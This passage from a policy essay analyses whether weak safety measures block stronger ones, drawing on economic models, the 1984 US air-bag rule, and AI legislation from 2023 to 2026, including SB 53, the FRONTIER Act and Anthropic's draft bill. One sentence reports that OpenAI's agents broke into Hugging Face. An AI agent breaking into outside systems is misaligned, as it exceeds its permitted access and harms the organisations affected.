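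Whether reformers should wait also depends on the type of election. In parliamentary systems such as Britain's, the winning party usually controls the agenda and the deciding votes, which makes agreement more likely and gives reformers more reason to wait. In American midterm elections, the president's party usually loses seats, which makes deadlock more likely and strengthens the case for taking a partial step before the election.

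If reformers are likely to gain control of both the agenda and the deciding vote later, a far-sighted opponent of regulation may even propose more reform now than a reformer would. In 1958 Britain's Conservative government allowed men and women who had not inherited a title to be appointed to the House of Lords for life. The Labour leader, Hugh Gaitskell, complained that this left the chamber's powers unchanged and gave it a "slightly more respectable appearance". Forty years later, the Conservative politician Andrew Tyrie argued that his party's reforms of that period had protected the Lords from abolition. He had the benefit of hindsight, but his account matches what Labour feared at the time.

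### Companies that restrain themselves

A voluntary measure can block a law without changing the existing law at all. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), which appeared in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000, companies limit their pollution just enough that the public no longer finds it worthwhile to campaign for a law. The model has three stages:

1. The companies decide how much to restrain themselves.
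2. Consumers decide whether to pay the costs of organizing. If they do, both sides lobby over how strict the law should be.
3. The companies produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a law would be worth 8 to the public and that campaigners would have to spend 3 in time and money to win it. If the companies do nothing, a campaign yields a net gain of 5. If they voluntarily provide 5 of the 8, the law would add only 3, so a campaign yields no net gain. People then have no reason to campaign, even though they would still like the law.

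The higher the cost of campaigning, the less the companies need to do to prevent a campaign. At a cost of 7 they can prevent one by providing 1, and at a cost above 8 they needn't provide anything. If campaigning costs very little, they may have to give up so much to prevent it that they would rather fight. Each company would also prefer the others to make the sacrifice, so they can prevent a law in a wider range of cases if they coordinate, for instance through a trade association. That fits the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, in which voluntary programs reduced demand for regulation most when a whole industry joined.

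Maxwell and colleagues conclude that, under certain conditions, both sides gain from this arrangement. The public could still have campaigned but chose not to, and everyone avoids the cost of a campaign. In the invented example, the public gets 5 either way, after campaign costs.

This conclusion is less reassuring for catastrophic risks. The consumers in the model are all alike and share the cost of campaigning equally. In a campaign for an AI law, a few organizations would bear most of the cost, while everybody would bear the extra risk if there were no law. The model also assumes that companies can't reverse their voluntary measures, as if they had built cleaner production into their factories. But an AI company can often withdraw a safety promise by editing a document. If it does so after the campaign has broken up, the public loses the voluntary measure and has to pay to organize again.

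The evidence in the 1998 version comes from seventeen toxic chemicals that US law did not restrict. Companies' releases of these chemicals fell by 40 percent from 1987 to 1992. States with more conservation group members per person had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped, which suggests that companies did more to limit pollution where campaigners posed a greater threat. The statistical analysis accounted for the possibility that pollution might affect membership, but other differences between states could still explain part of the result.

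A federal disclosure law may have helped cause the fall. From 1987, it required companies to report their releases of more than 400 chemicals, and the government first published the figures in June 1989. Maxwell and colleagues argue that this made it easier for campaigners to inform themselves and organize, so companies had to do more to prevent stricter laws. Since nobody had collected the data before 1987, we can't tell how fast releases were already falling. If the argument is right, a duty to publish AI safety plans could make people safer and still leave them without a strong law, because companies would improve just enough to prevent one.

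*Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2016) shows that if a company's voluntary restraint fails to prevent a law, regulators may demand more from that company because it has revealed that it can do more. An AI company that demonstrates a reliable way to halt its own systems makes a shutdown law look more technically workable. The company may therefore have a reason to keep quiet about it, and legislators who judge what is attainable by what companies say they can do will then demand too little.

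In 1995, German industry associations tried to prevent a law by declaring that they would voluntarily limit their contribution to climate change. The government shelved plans for an energy tax, and industry faced no new one until 1999, when a different governing coalition raised energy taxes. The declaration may not have caused the whole four-year delay, since the earlier government might have failed to pass its tax anyway. But it gave reluctant ministers an alternative to cite.

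### The American air-bag rule

In 1984 the US government issued a regulation that explicitly allowed a weaker safety measure to crowd out a stronger one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had been considering automatic restraints, which protect people in a crash without any effort on their part, since the late 1960s. The two main kinds are air bags and belts that move into place when the door closes. About one in eight people in the front seats of cars wore an ordinary seat belt.

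NHTSA canceled a requirement for automatic restraints in 1981, but in 1983 the Supreme Court held that it had not given adequate reasons. The Transportation Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, then had to decide what to do. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) set out her decision:

- Carmakers had to fit automatic restraints in 10 percent of new cars from September 1986, 25 percent from September 1987, 40 percent from September 1988, and all of them from September 1989.
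- The government would drop the requirement if, by April 1, 1989, states with two-thirds of the US population had passed laws that made people wear seat belts and met federal criteria.
- During the first three years, a car that protected its driver with something other than an automatic belt, such as an air bag, counted as one and a half cars.

It was not obvious which measure was weaker. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) reproduces the department's estimates of how many additional deaths each would prevent per year once every car on the road had automatic restraints. The middle estimates were as follows.

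| Measure | Deaths prevented each year |
|---|---|
| Air bags alone | 6,190 |
| Automatic belts, if 20 percent of people use them | 750 |
| Automatic belts, if 70 percent use them | 6,270 |
| Belt laws in every state, if 40 percent obey | 3,220 |
| Belt laws in every state, if 70 percent obey | 6,720 |

These estimates make belt laws look as good as air bags if most people obeyed them. But carmakers could escape the federal rule if belt laws covered only two-thirds of the population. If deaths are spread in proportion to population, such laws would prevent about 4,500 deaths a year with 70 percent obedience and 2,100 with 40 percent. Both figures are below the estimate for air bags but far above the lower estimate for automatic belts, which the federal rule also allowed. The loss from dropping the rule depended on whether carmakers would have installed air bags or automatic belts, and they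 had not yet decided.

Belt laws could also work faster because they protected people in the cars they already owned, whereas a rule for new cars would take many years to reach the whole fleet. The department expected effectively enforced belt laws to bring the greatest benefits soonest, at almost no extra cost.

Carmakers generally favored belt laws and opposed a requirement for automatic restraints, though they disliked linking the two. Insurers wanted both and argued that the government should not treat them as alternatives. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, in *GM Seat Belt Drive Merely a Smoke Screen to Kill Air Bags*, accused General Motors of lobbying for belt laws in dozens of states to get rid of the federal rule. He claimed the company's chairman was privately boasting of winning over states with two-thirds of the population within a year. Nader was a longtime opponent of General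 Motors, but the rule did give carmakers a reason to do what he described. The CDC, the US public health agency, found that legislators introduced belt bills in 1985 in 47 of the 49 states that held sessions.

California tried to pass a belt law without helping to end the federal requirement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Assembly OKs Seat Belt Bill*, the bill would fine drivers who didn't wear belts and require air bags or other automatic restraints in new cars from 1989, with a penalty of up to $500 for each car without them. The legislature added a provision voiding the belt law if the federal government counted Californians toward the two-thirds needed to end its requirement. *Highway to Self-Destruction*, an editorial in the same newspaper, called the arrangement absurd. It predicted that federal officials would count Californians anyway, leaving the state without a belt law that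 could have saved many lives.

The federal requirement survived. Rice (1991), NHTSA's chief counsel, wrote in a letter that the Transportation Secretary had never determined that enough states had passed suitable laws, and that the rule did not require the Secretary to decide either way. Automatic restraints therefore became mandatory in all new cars on September 1, 1989.

The requirement for automatic restraints was the default. To avoid it, carmakers needed many states to act in ways that met federal criteria, and then needed the Secretary to make a finding by a deadline. If any of those steps failed, the requirement would stand. If a legislature passes a publication law and hopes to add audits later, supporters of audits will be in the carmakers' position and have to win every step.

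The escape clause may also have helped make the requirement attainable. The Reagan administration opposed new regulation, and the head of its regulatory review office argued against the requirement in meetings at the White House. Albaum, a former insurance executive who supported air bags, reports that Dole's team expected the emphasis on state action to make a favorable impression there. But the department acknowledged in the published rule that the Supreme Court's decision prevented it from simply canceling the requirement at that time. Dole might therefore have been able to impose the requirement without an escape clause. If not, the clause was worth accepting, because even a requirement that carmakers might escape was better than none.

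Belt laws and air bags competed only because of a clause that officials chose to write into the 1984 rule. The rule did not specifically require air bags, but buyers came to prefer them to automatic belts, and by the early 1990s carmakers had found that driver air bags helped sell cars. The U.S. Congress later stated in law that air bags supplement seat belts and do not replace them, and that every state should adopt and enforce a belt law. Someone who looked only at the 1984 rule might have wrongly concluded that a society willing to accept one of these measures would refuse the other.

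### Features that limit blocking

A sponsor who worries that a weak law will block a stronger one can often reduce that risk when drafting the weak law. The simplest protection is a sentence saying that the law sets only a minimum standard. That sentence is worth including even if no state plans stricter rules, because courts may otherwise have to decide whether the legislature meant to allow them.

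An expiry date deals with the bargaining problem. If the publication law in the example above expires just after the election, the fallback returns to 0 and a bill at 8 can pass again. Reformers get the law's benefit until the election and then have the same prospects as if they had waited. So in this example, an expiring law is always better for them than no law. It is better than a permanent law only if agreement after the election is likely enough, because a permanent law would survive a deadlock.

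A legislature may renew an expiring law out of habit, in which case the law continues to block a stronger one. Britain adopted a formula in 1978 as a temporary way to adjust public spending in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and was still using it almost forty years later. If a law sets a ceiling on state rules, sponsors can make only the ceiling expire, so that states regain their powers and companies still have to publish their plans.

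A review clause requires officials to report on a law, or legislators to reconsider it, by a set date. This guarantees the subject some time on a crowded calendar but leaves the existing law as the fallback. If that law is at 2, the deciding legislator who wants it at 4 will still reject a bill at 8. The review helps if it changes her mind. If it shows that companies ignore their own safety plans, and she decides that the law should be at 5, the strictest bill she will accept rises from 6 to 8. A small change in what she wants can therefore undo the blocking effect of the publication law, which is a good reason to have an independent body write the review.

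Legislators can also let an agency tighten the rules without another vote. Suppose the publication law starts at 2 but allows an agency to raise the standard to 5. If the agency does so, the deciding legislator will not vote for anything stricter, so the sponsor loses the chance of a law at 6. If the agency would use its power, this is still the better choice for the sponsor unless the bill at 6 has more than a 75 percent chance of passing. An agency that depends on the companies for information or staff might never raise the standard.

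The air-bag rule also supports the earlier idea of writing a start date for outside audits into the publication law. If that law includes an escape clause, its conditions should be hard to meet with a weaker substitute. The 1984 rule would have been safer if, to avoid the requirement, carmakers had needed laws covering the whole population and evidence that most people obeyed them.

Sponsors may lose votes by adding any of these protections, because some legislators support a weak law in order to block a stronger one. If a company stops supporting a publication duty once the sponsor adds a floor clause, it may have mainly wanted the ceiling. It may also just want a single set of rules, which the sponsor can test by offering a ceiling with a much stricter standard.

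## AI safeguards from 2023 to 2026 judged by this test

Since 2023, people on both sides of the AI policy debate have rejected available measures by comparing them with unattainable ones. Some safety campaigners compared company policies with a worldwide pause, while some opponents of state laws compared those laws with a federal law that Congress was not close to passing. By late 2026, critics of a weak federal bill had a more realistic alternative, because a stronger bill had already been drafted and had sponsors from both parties.

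### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company lists the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one in September 2023 and called it a responsible scaling policy. The company promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

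Leahy and Gabe complained that such policies made a real stop look unnecessary. Two of the best-known defenses came in October 2023. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy and married to Anthropic's president, wrote that he would choose a worldwide pause if it were up to him. Since it wasn't, he favored frameworks as a compromise with people who were less worried. Christiano, whose research organization had helped develop the idea, thought an enforced worldwide pause would reduce risk more than even good frameworks would. But he expected a pause to be very hard to achieve and didn't want it to be the only option. He also predicted that frameworks would make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have serious reservations about them if he expected the opposite.

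A pause was a poor comparison in 2023. Thousands of people signed an open letter that March asking companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but no leading company stopped and no government tried to make them. A binding law was more realistic. California's legislature passed such a bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, less than a year after Anthropic published its policy. The frameworks evidently hadn't made legislators unwilling to act, although OpenAI cited its own safety work when it opposed the bill.

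So far, Christiano's prediction has come true for laws that require developers to write and publish frameworks. California's SB 53 and the main federal bills of 2026 contain this requirement, which legislators took from what companies had already tried. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This fits the earlier conjecture that voluntary programs help to pass laws requiring the same thing but make stricter laws harder to pass. It also fits the simpler explanation that companies lobby hardest against rules that would change what they do.

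In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SB 53 was already in force but didn't prevent the change, because it lets a company drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy.

This should lower the value anyone places on such promises. Suppose a framework would remove 1 point of risk if the company kept to it, and a strong law with a 10 percent chance of passing would remove 10 points. If the company is certain to keep its promise, the framework does no net harm, even if it rules out the law. If there is a 50 percent chance that the company will drop the promise, the framework removes only half a point of risk on average, and it does net harm if it cuts the law's chance of passing to below about 5 percent.

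On the fixed-appetite view, the frameworks probably used up little of the appetite for a binding law, because companies adopted them voluntarily and could change them. If they did crowd out a law, it was by reassuring people, and Anthropic's change of policy gave people a reason to be less reassured. On the expandable view, the frameworks helped produce publication laws but have not yet produced a law that would make a company pause. If a company will pause only when it is far ahead, getting it to pause at other times requires a rule that also binds its rivals.

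### California's two bills

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and publish a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent disasters, and be able to shut a model down. Salib considered the bill light-touch because companies would have chosen their own safeguards and private citizens could not have sued them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his reasons was that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. His argument resembled Eleveld and Jaisimha's earlier worry that the weakened bill would make legislators complacent.

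The veto of SB 1047 is a small test of the view that society's appetite for safety is fixed. If passing the bill would have used up some of California's willingness to adopt something stricter, the veto should have preserved that willingness. Instead, the next year's bill was lighter. This is only one case, and both bills needed the same governor's signature, so the result may reflect his preferences more than the state's.

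SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, requires developers to publish their safety policies and risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Anthropic said it would prefer federal rules but that AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to agree on them. It also said the failure of SB 1047 had influenced its decision to support the law.

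Supporters of SB 53 did not give up SB 1047 to get it, because Newsom had just rejected the stricter duties and would be governor until January 2027. Overriding him would have taken a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and the legislature had not overridden any governor in more than forty years. The nearest alternative was SB 53 with the audit requirement that legislators removed. That version had been drafted and had a sponsor, but nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed it. If he would have, the state gave up whatever benefit outside audits would have brought from 2030.

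A critic could reply that SB 53 should be compared with a stricter bill in 2027, under a new governor. Even then, SB 53 does little harm on the fixed-appetite view, because it uses so little of society's appetite for safety that the new governor could still sign the 8-unit measure from the running example.

Later events lend some support to the expandable view. New York and Illinois also passed safety laws for the most advanced models. Anthropic endorsed progressively stricter bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic pushes states to compete on ever-tougher AI safety rules* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. OpenAI preferred states to pass matching bills, an approach its lobbyist Chris Lehane called "reverse federalism".

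California's SB 53 could encourage stricter laws or discourage them, depending on which company's lobbying succeeds. Under Anthropic's approach, it would be the first in a series of increasingly strict laws. Under OpenAI's, other states would copy it and then have a reason not to depart from it, since doing so would mean their laws no longer matched. Other states acted after California, but that doesn't prove California caused their laws, because AI was becoming more capable and more alarming throughout this period.

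### Opponents of state laws who waited for Congress

People who want lighter regulation can also reject an attainable law for the sake of an unattainable one. According to Salib's 2025 article, the commentators Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein agreed that AI could cause large disasters and that governments should pass targeted rules against such disasters. But each opposed at least one state bill containing such rules, and all three favored a ban on state AI laws, expecting a uniform federal law.

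Frazier criticized New York's RAISE Act. The version the state legislature passed required companies that spend at least $100 million on training to publish a safety plan and adopt appropriate safeguards against disasters. The state attorney general could sue violators for $10 million to $30 million. Frazier objected that key terms were vague, that the attorney general lacked resources, and that there might be too few independent auditors. Salib answered that some of these objections would apply to any law, and that no better-drafted federal law was available.

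Events in Congress mostly proved him right. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had opposed the ban because it came with no federal plan and would have left the country with neither state rules nor a national policy (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). In October, Ball, who had recently left a government post, proposed a federal disclosure law with a three-year bar on certain state laws. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that his doubts about preemption's political prospects had only grown. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December, when Congress had made little progress (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December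 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

The weak measure here was the RAISE Act, a state bill, and the strong one, by its opponents' own standards, was a careful national law. In 2025 such a law had hardly any chance of passing, so someone who wanted protection against disasters had little to gain by rejecting the state bill. This holds whether society's appetite for safety is fixed or can grow, because the state bill could barely lower a chance that was already close to zero.

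State laws need not have reduced that chance either. Salib noted that Congress could still override them later if they became a confusing mix. They may even have created demand for a national law, since companies dislike following different rules in each state. Representative Scott Peters praised the uniform standards in a federal bill he supported in 2026, according to Rep. Obernolte's office. But Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a group that studies technology policy, argued that overriding state laws becomes harder as more states pass differing ones (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)). If both points are right, state laws made a federal law more likely, but one less likely to override them.

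Salib's pessimism can also go out of date. In June 2025 he expected no federal action on AI safety "anytime soon", and Congress had passed no AI safety law by early December 2026. But a Republican and a Democrat introduced a serious bill only thirteen months after he wrote. Someone who had treated his judgment as settled for the rest of Trump's term would have missed this change.

### The June draft and the July bill

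On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and have licensed auditors check their compliance every six months. It would also have barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models. Both provisions would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

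The bar on state laws drew most of the criticism. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. In a joint letter, 203 lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the provision to get state laws struck down in court. The draft would also have preempted a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

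The critics' best attainable alternative was a version of the same bill that overrode fewer state rules, and the sponsors introduced one seven weeks later. The FRONTIER Act overrides state rules only on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the draft, now supported the bill, according to Rep. Trahan's office. The critics seem to have lost nothing by refusing the first version. They can't take all the credit for the narrower bill, though, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two weeks before the sponsors introduced it.

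The new bill is much stronger than a publication law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties increase with a developer's size:

- All developers of such models must report serious safety incidents and publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks.
- Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and have an outsider audit their compliance every year.
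- Developers with at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

The two larger groups also have minimum revenue requirements. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. Later orders could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew them. A company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day. This suspension power is close to the shutdown power in the running example.

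The bill's ceiling on state rules has two weaknesses that can cause direct harm, meaning a loss of protection that people already have. The first is that the ceiling has no delayed start, while companies would have up to a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the ceiling's targets, so those states could lose their own rules months before the federal ones began. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill but asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready (*What They're Saying*, Rep. Trahan's office).

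The other weakness is that the federal duties apply only above certain thresholds, which officials could raise but not lower. Better training methods may let companies build dangerous models with less computation. States could not fill this gap, because the ceiling bars them from imposing new duties in the three areas on any company that builds an AI model, including companies too small for the federal rules.

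Losing future state laws is a separate drawback. The June draft would have blocked a wider range of them for three years, while the July bill blocks a narrower range with no end date. Legislators who expect the worst danger before 2030 should care mostly about the range, because three years may cover most of the period that matters to them.

Whether the July bill was worth passing doesn't depend much on the size of society's appetite for safety. Its audits and emergency orders went well beyond any state law, so people would have gained protection once the federal duties began. If the appetite is fixed, the bill could still have used up the willingness to pass something stricter. If the appetite can grow, the bill's licensed auditors and new Commerce Department office would have built some of the expertise that stricter rules need. Either way, delaying the ceiling would have removed most of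 the direct harm with little downside.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it in court.

Congress was out of session until after the November elections, so it couldn't have passed a federal law that month instead of the accord. The accord also couldn't override state laws. The best attainable alternative was therefore a law in 2027 or later, and the danger was that the accord would reduce demand for one.

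On the fixed view, this danger comes more from how impressive the accord looks than from its cost. The accord covers most of the leading American developers, and Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programs reduced support for strict rules most when a whole industry joined. However, the exit poll taken five weeks after the accord suggests that voters still cared about AI. Nobody can tell how much more they would have cared without it.

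On the expandable view, the accord could make later laws easier to pass by establishing audits before legislators require them. Companies would already have hired auditors, and a bill's opponents could no longer say that audits were unworkable. But this would only work if the companies let auditors see something important. Otherwise, the accord will mostly give reluctant legislators a reason to wait.

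### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill among members of Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft resembles the FRONTIER Act but differs in who may stop a model and how closely the government supervises the auditors. The table is based partly on Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and partly on comments by Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI.

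| | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Scale of harm required | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Outside evaluators | Need a government license | Register with the government but need no license |
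| Federal rules for safety frameworks | Commerce must set minimum requirements | Almost no power to set rules |
| State rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | Bars new duties on developers | Overrides them |

In support of the draft, an Anthropic spokesperson said it would let the federal government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models" and require developers to test their models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a security program (Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*). In June the company had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer enough, and the draft is consistent with that because it goes beyond publication.

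Anthropic had also already called for limits on government power in the framework it published in June, which proposed procedural, judicial and structural safeguards against overbroad discretion by agencies. The company has a particular reason to want them, because the Trump administration barred it from Pentagon contracts in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. An official who can stop any model on short notice could use that power to punish a company the president dislikes, and requiring a judge's approval makes that harder.

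This argument has merit even for people who care only about safety. If an administration used a shutdown power against its critics, companies and voters might see all such powers as political weapons, and a later Congress might repeal them. Bullock preferred the FRONTIER Act but granted that someone who took safety seriously might weaken the emergency power if they distrusted the executive branch. He also found the draft better in some respects, because auditing would be ongoing and auditors would have better access to information. He credited Anthropic with proposing more than other leading developers had.

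The critics agreed that the draft contained some good provisions, but thought these did not justify its bar on state action. Zvi, who had not yet read the whole draft when he wrote, collected reactions from several people who had. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, concluded that the draft would leave people less protected against catastrophic risks than existing law does. He pointed to a provision that appeared to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend an AI model. Only the federal government could then suspend a model, and it would have to show that nothing else would prevent the catastrophe. The draft would also require the judge to consider the harm to the developer, but not the harm from leaving the model running.

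By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue an order even if the company could take some other corrective action. It would also preserve general state laws that don't target AI developers. Anthropic's draft is not unusual in stopping other federal officials from halting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, since the FRONTIER Act would do the same.

Bullock also objected that companies would choose and pay their own auditors, and that without licenses the auditors might compete by offering the least troublesome inspections. Anthropic might choose a demanding auditor anyway, but the law would have to work for companies that wouldn't.

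Under Anthropic's June framework, Congress should not override state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, judged the draft by that condition. He thought it was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws, for example in its deadlines for reporting incidents and its treatment of models that companies use internally. If he is right, the draft fails Anthropic's condition. Anthropic could answer that a federal power to stop a model matters more than a shorter reporting deadline, but the condition did not allow for such trade-offs.

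### Separating the two losses

Calvin objects that the draft would remove existing protections, which a legislator can check by comparing texts. Zvi emphasizes that a stronger law had become possible since the summer, so it made little sense to settle for a weaker one. Assessing that claim requires a forecast of whether a stronger law could pass.

In the running example, suppose existing state laws remove 2 points of risk, and a strong law that would remove 10 has a 30 percent chance of passing if Congress rejects the federal draft. Rejecting the draft then removes an expected 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2, or 4.4 points. The value of passing it depends on how much risk the draft would remove after replacing the state laws, and on q, the chance that the strong law would still pass afterward.

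| Protection under the draft | Immediate change | Lowest q that justifies passing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | Loss of 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 2 points | None | 0.30 |
| 3 points | Gain of 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 points | Gain of 2 | 0.07 |

If Calvin is right, the first row applies, and passing the draft makes sense only if it would raise the strong law's chance above 30 percent. Even if the draft crowded nothing out, people would still lose 0.5 points of existing protection. If Anthropic is right that the draft would greatly improve on present law, the last row may apply. The draft would then be worth passing unless it cut the strong law's chance from 30 percent to below 7 percent.

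So the two assumptions about appetite determine whether to accept the draft only in the lower rows. Someone who accepts the estimates in the 3-point row should reject the draft if they think it would use up most of Congress's willingness to act, and accept it if they think it would build support for stricter rules. In the first row, someone who thinks appetite can grow would need to expect the draft to actually raise the strong law's chances, which is harder to argue for a law that takes powers away from states.

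### Whether the next Congress could do better

Critics of the October draft argued that political support for safety had risen quickly. In July, Bullock had called the FRONTIER Act the best AI safety bill ever introduced, but thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". By October, after the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, he expected audit bills in the coming months to be significantly better and more ambitious than Anthropic's. Zvi's main concern was that the companies would use the last weeks of a Republican Congress to override important state laws in exchange for transparency and little enforcement.

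The elections strengthened this case. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats for the Congress that starts in January 2027. House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus of more than two dozen. Trahan began revising the FRONTIER Act and released a summary of the changes on November 19. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

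A stronger federal law therefore has a sponsor and an outline, which is more than critics of weak measures can usually offer. But Trump, who dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces", will be president until January 2029 and can veto it. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats hold 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so if Trahan's side lost no Democrats, it would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even without a veto, opponents could use the filibuster to require 60 Senate votes, including at least four Republicans.

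Some Republicans might agree. Nearly all Republican senators voted in 2025 to drop the ten-year ban on state laws, and Trump has been willing to restrict one company's models. But Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes by December 1, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him. His name on the July bill was some of the best evidence that a strong federal law could attract Republican votes.

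A rough calculation shows how much Republican support Trahan could lose before the revised bill became the worse choice. Suppose existing state laws are worth 2 points, the July bill 5, and the revised bill 7 because states could add to it. If neither bill passes, the 2 points from state law remain. If the July bill has a 30 percent chance of passing, pursuing it is worth 2.9 points on average. The revised bill is the better choice if its chance is above 18 percent. If losing Obernolte would cut that chance to 10 percent, Trahan would do better to keep him.

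Critics of the October draft have a stronger argument about the states, where the president has no veto. The November elections gave Democrats 30 governorships and full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. A federal ceiling passed in December 2026, before these governments had met, would stop them from adopting new rules on disclosure, audits and incidents. A Democratic Congress would then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority to remove it. If Congress passes nothing, the states keep the power to adopt such rules.

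This weakens the argument that the October draft was the best anyone could get in Washington. Even if that were true, advocates could have got stronger rules from Illinois or Massachusetts. Anthropic was itself asking states for stricter laws as recently as July. The company could reply that no state law covers a developer with no business in that state, and that a patchwork of state laws may never include a workable power to stop a model. Those are good reasons to want a federal law, but they don't explain why it must also block stricter state rules.

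Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, defends federal preemption by arguing that inconsistent state requirements are especially costly for smaller businesses and could lead some to leave a state. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster use of AI would increase tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Smaller businesses would gain little from preemption limited to catastrophic risk, because the strictest duties in the state safety laws fall mainly on the largest developers.

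Trahan's floor avoids most of the legal harm whether society's appetite for safety is fixed or can grow. If appetite is fixed, a federal law might still leave legislators and voters less willing to accept state rules, but states would keep the power to act. If it can grow, state officials could build on the federal audits and incident reports. However, how well a floor clause protects state laws depends on the test for applying it. A state law might demand more audits but exempt more companies, and a developer could argue in court that the law was not more protective overall. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. As of November 29, Trahan had released only the summary of her revised bill, so states could not yet tell who would decide which of their laws survived.
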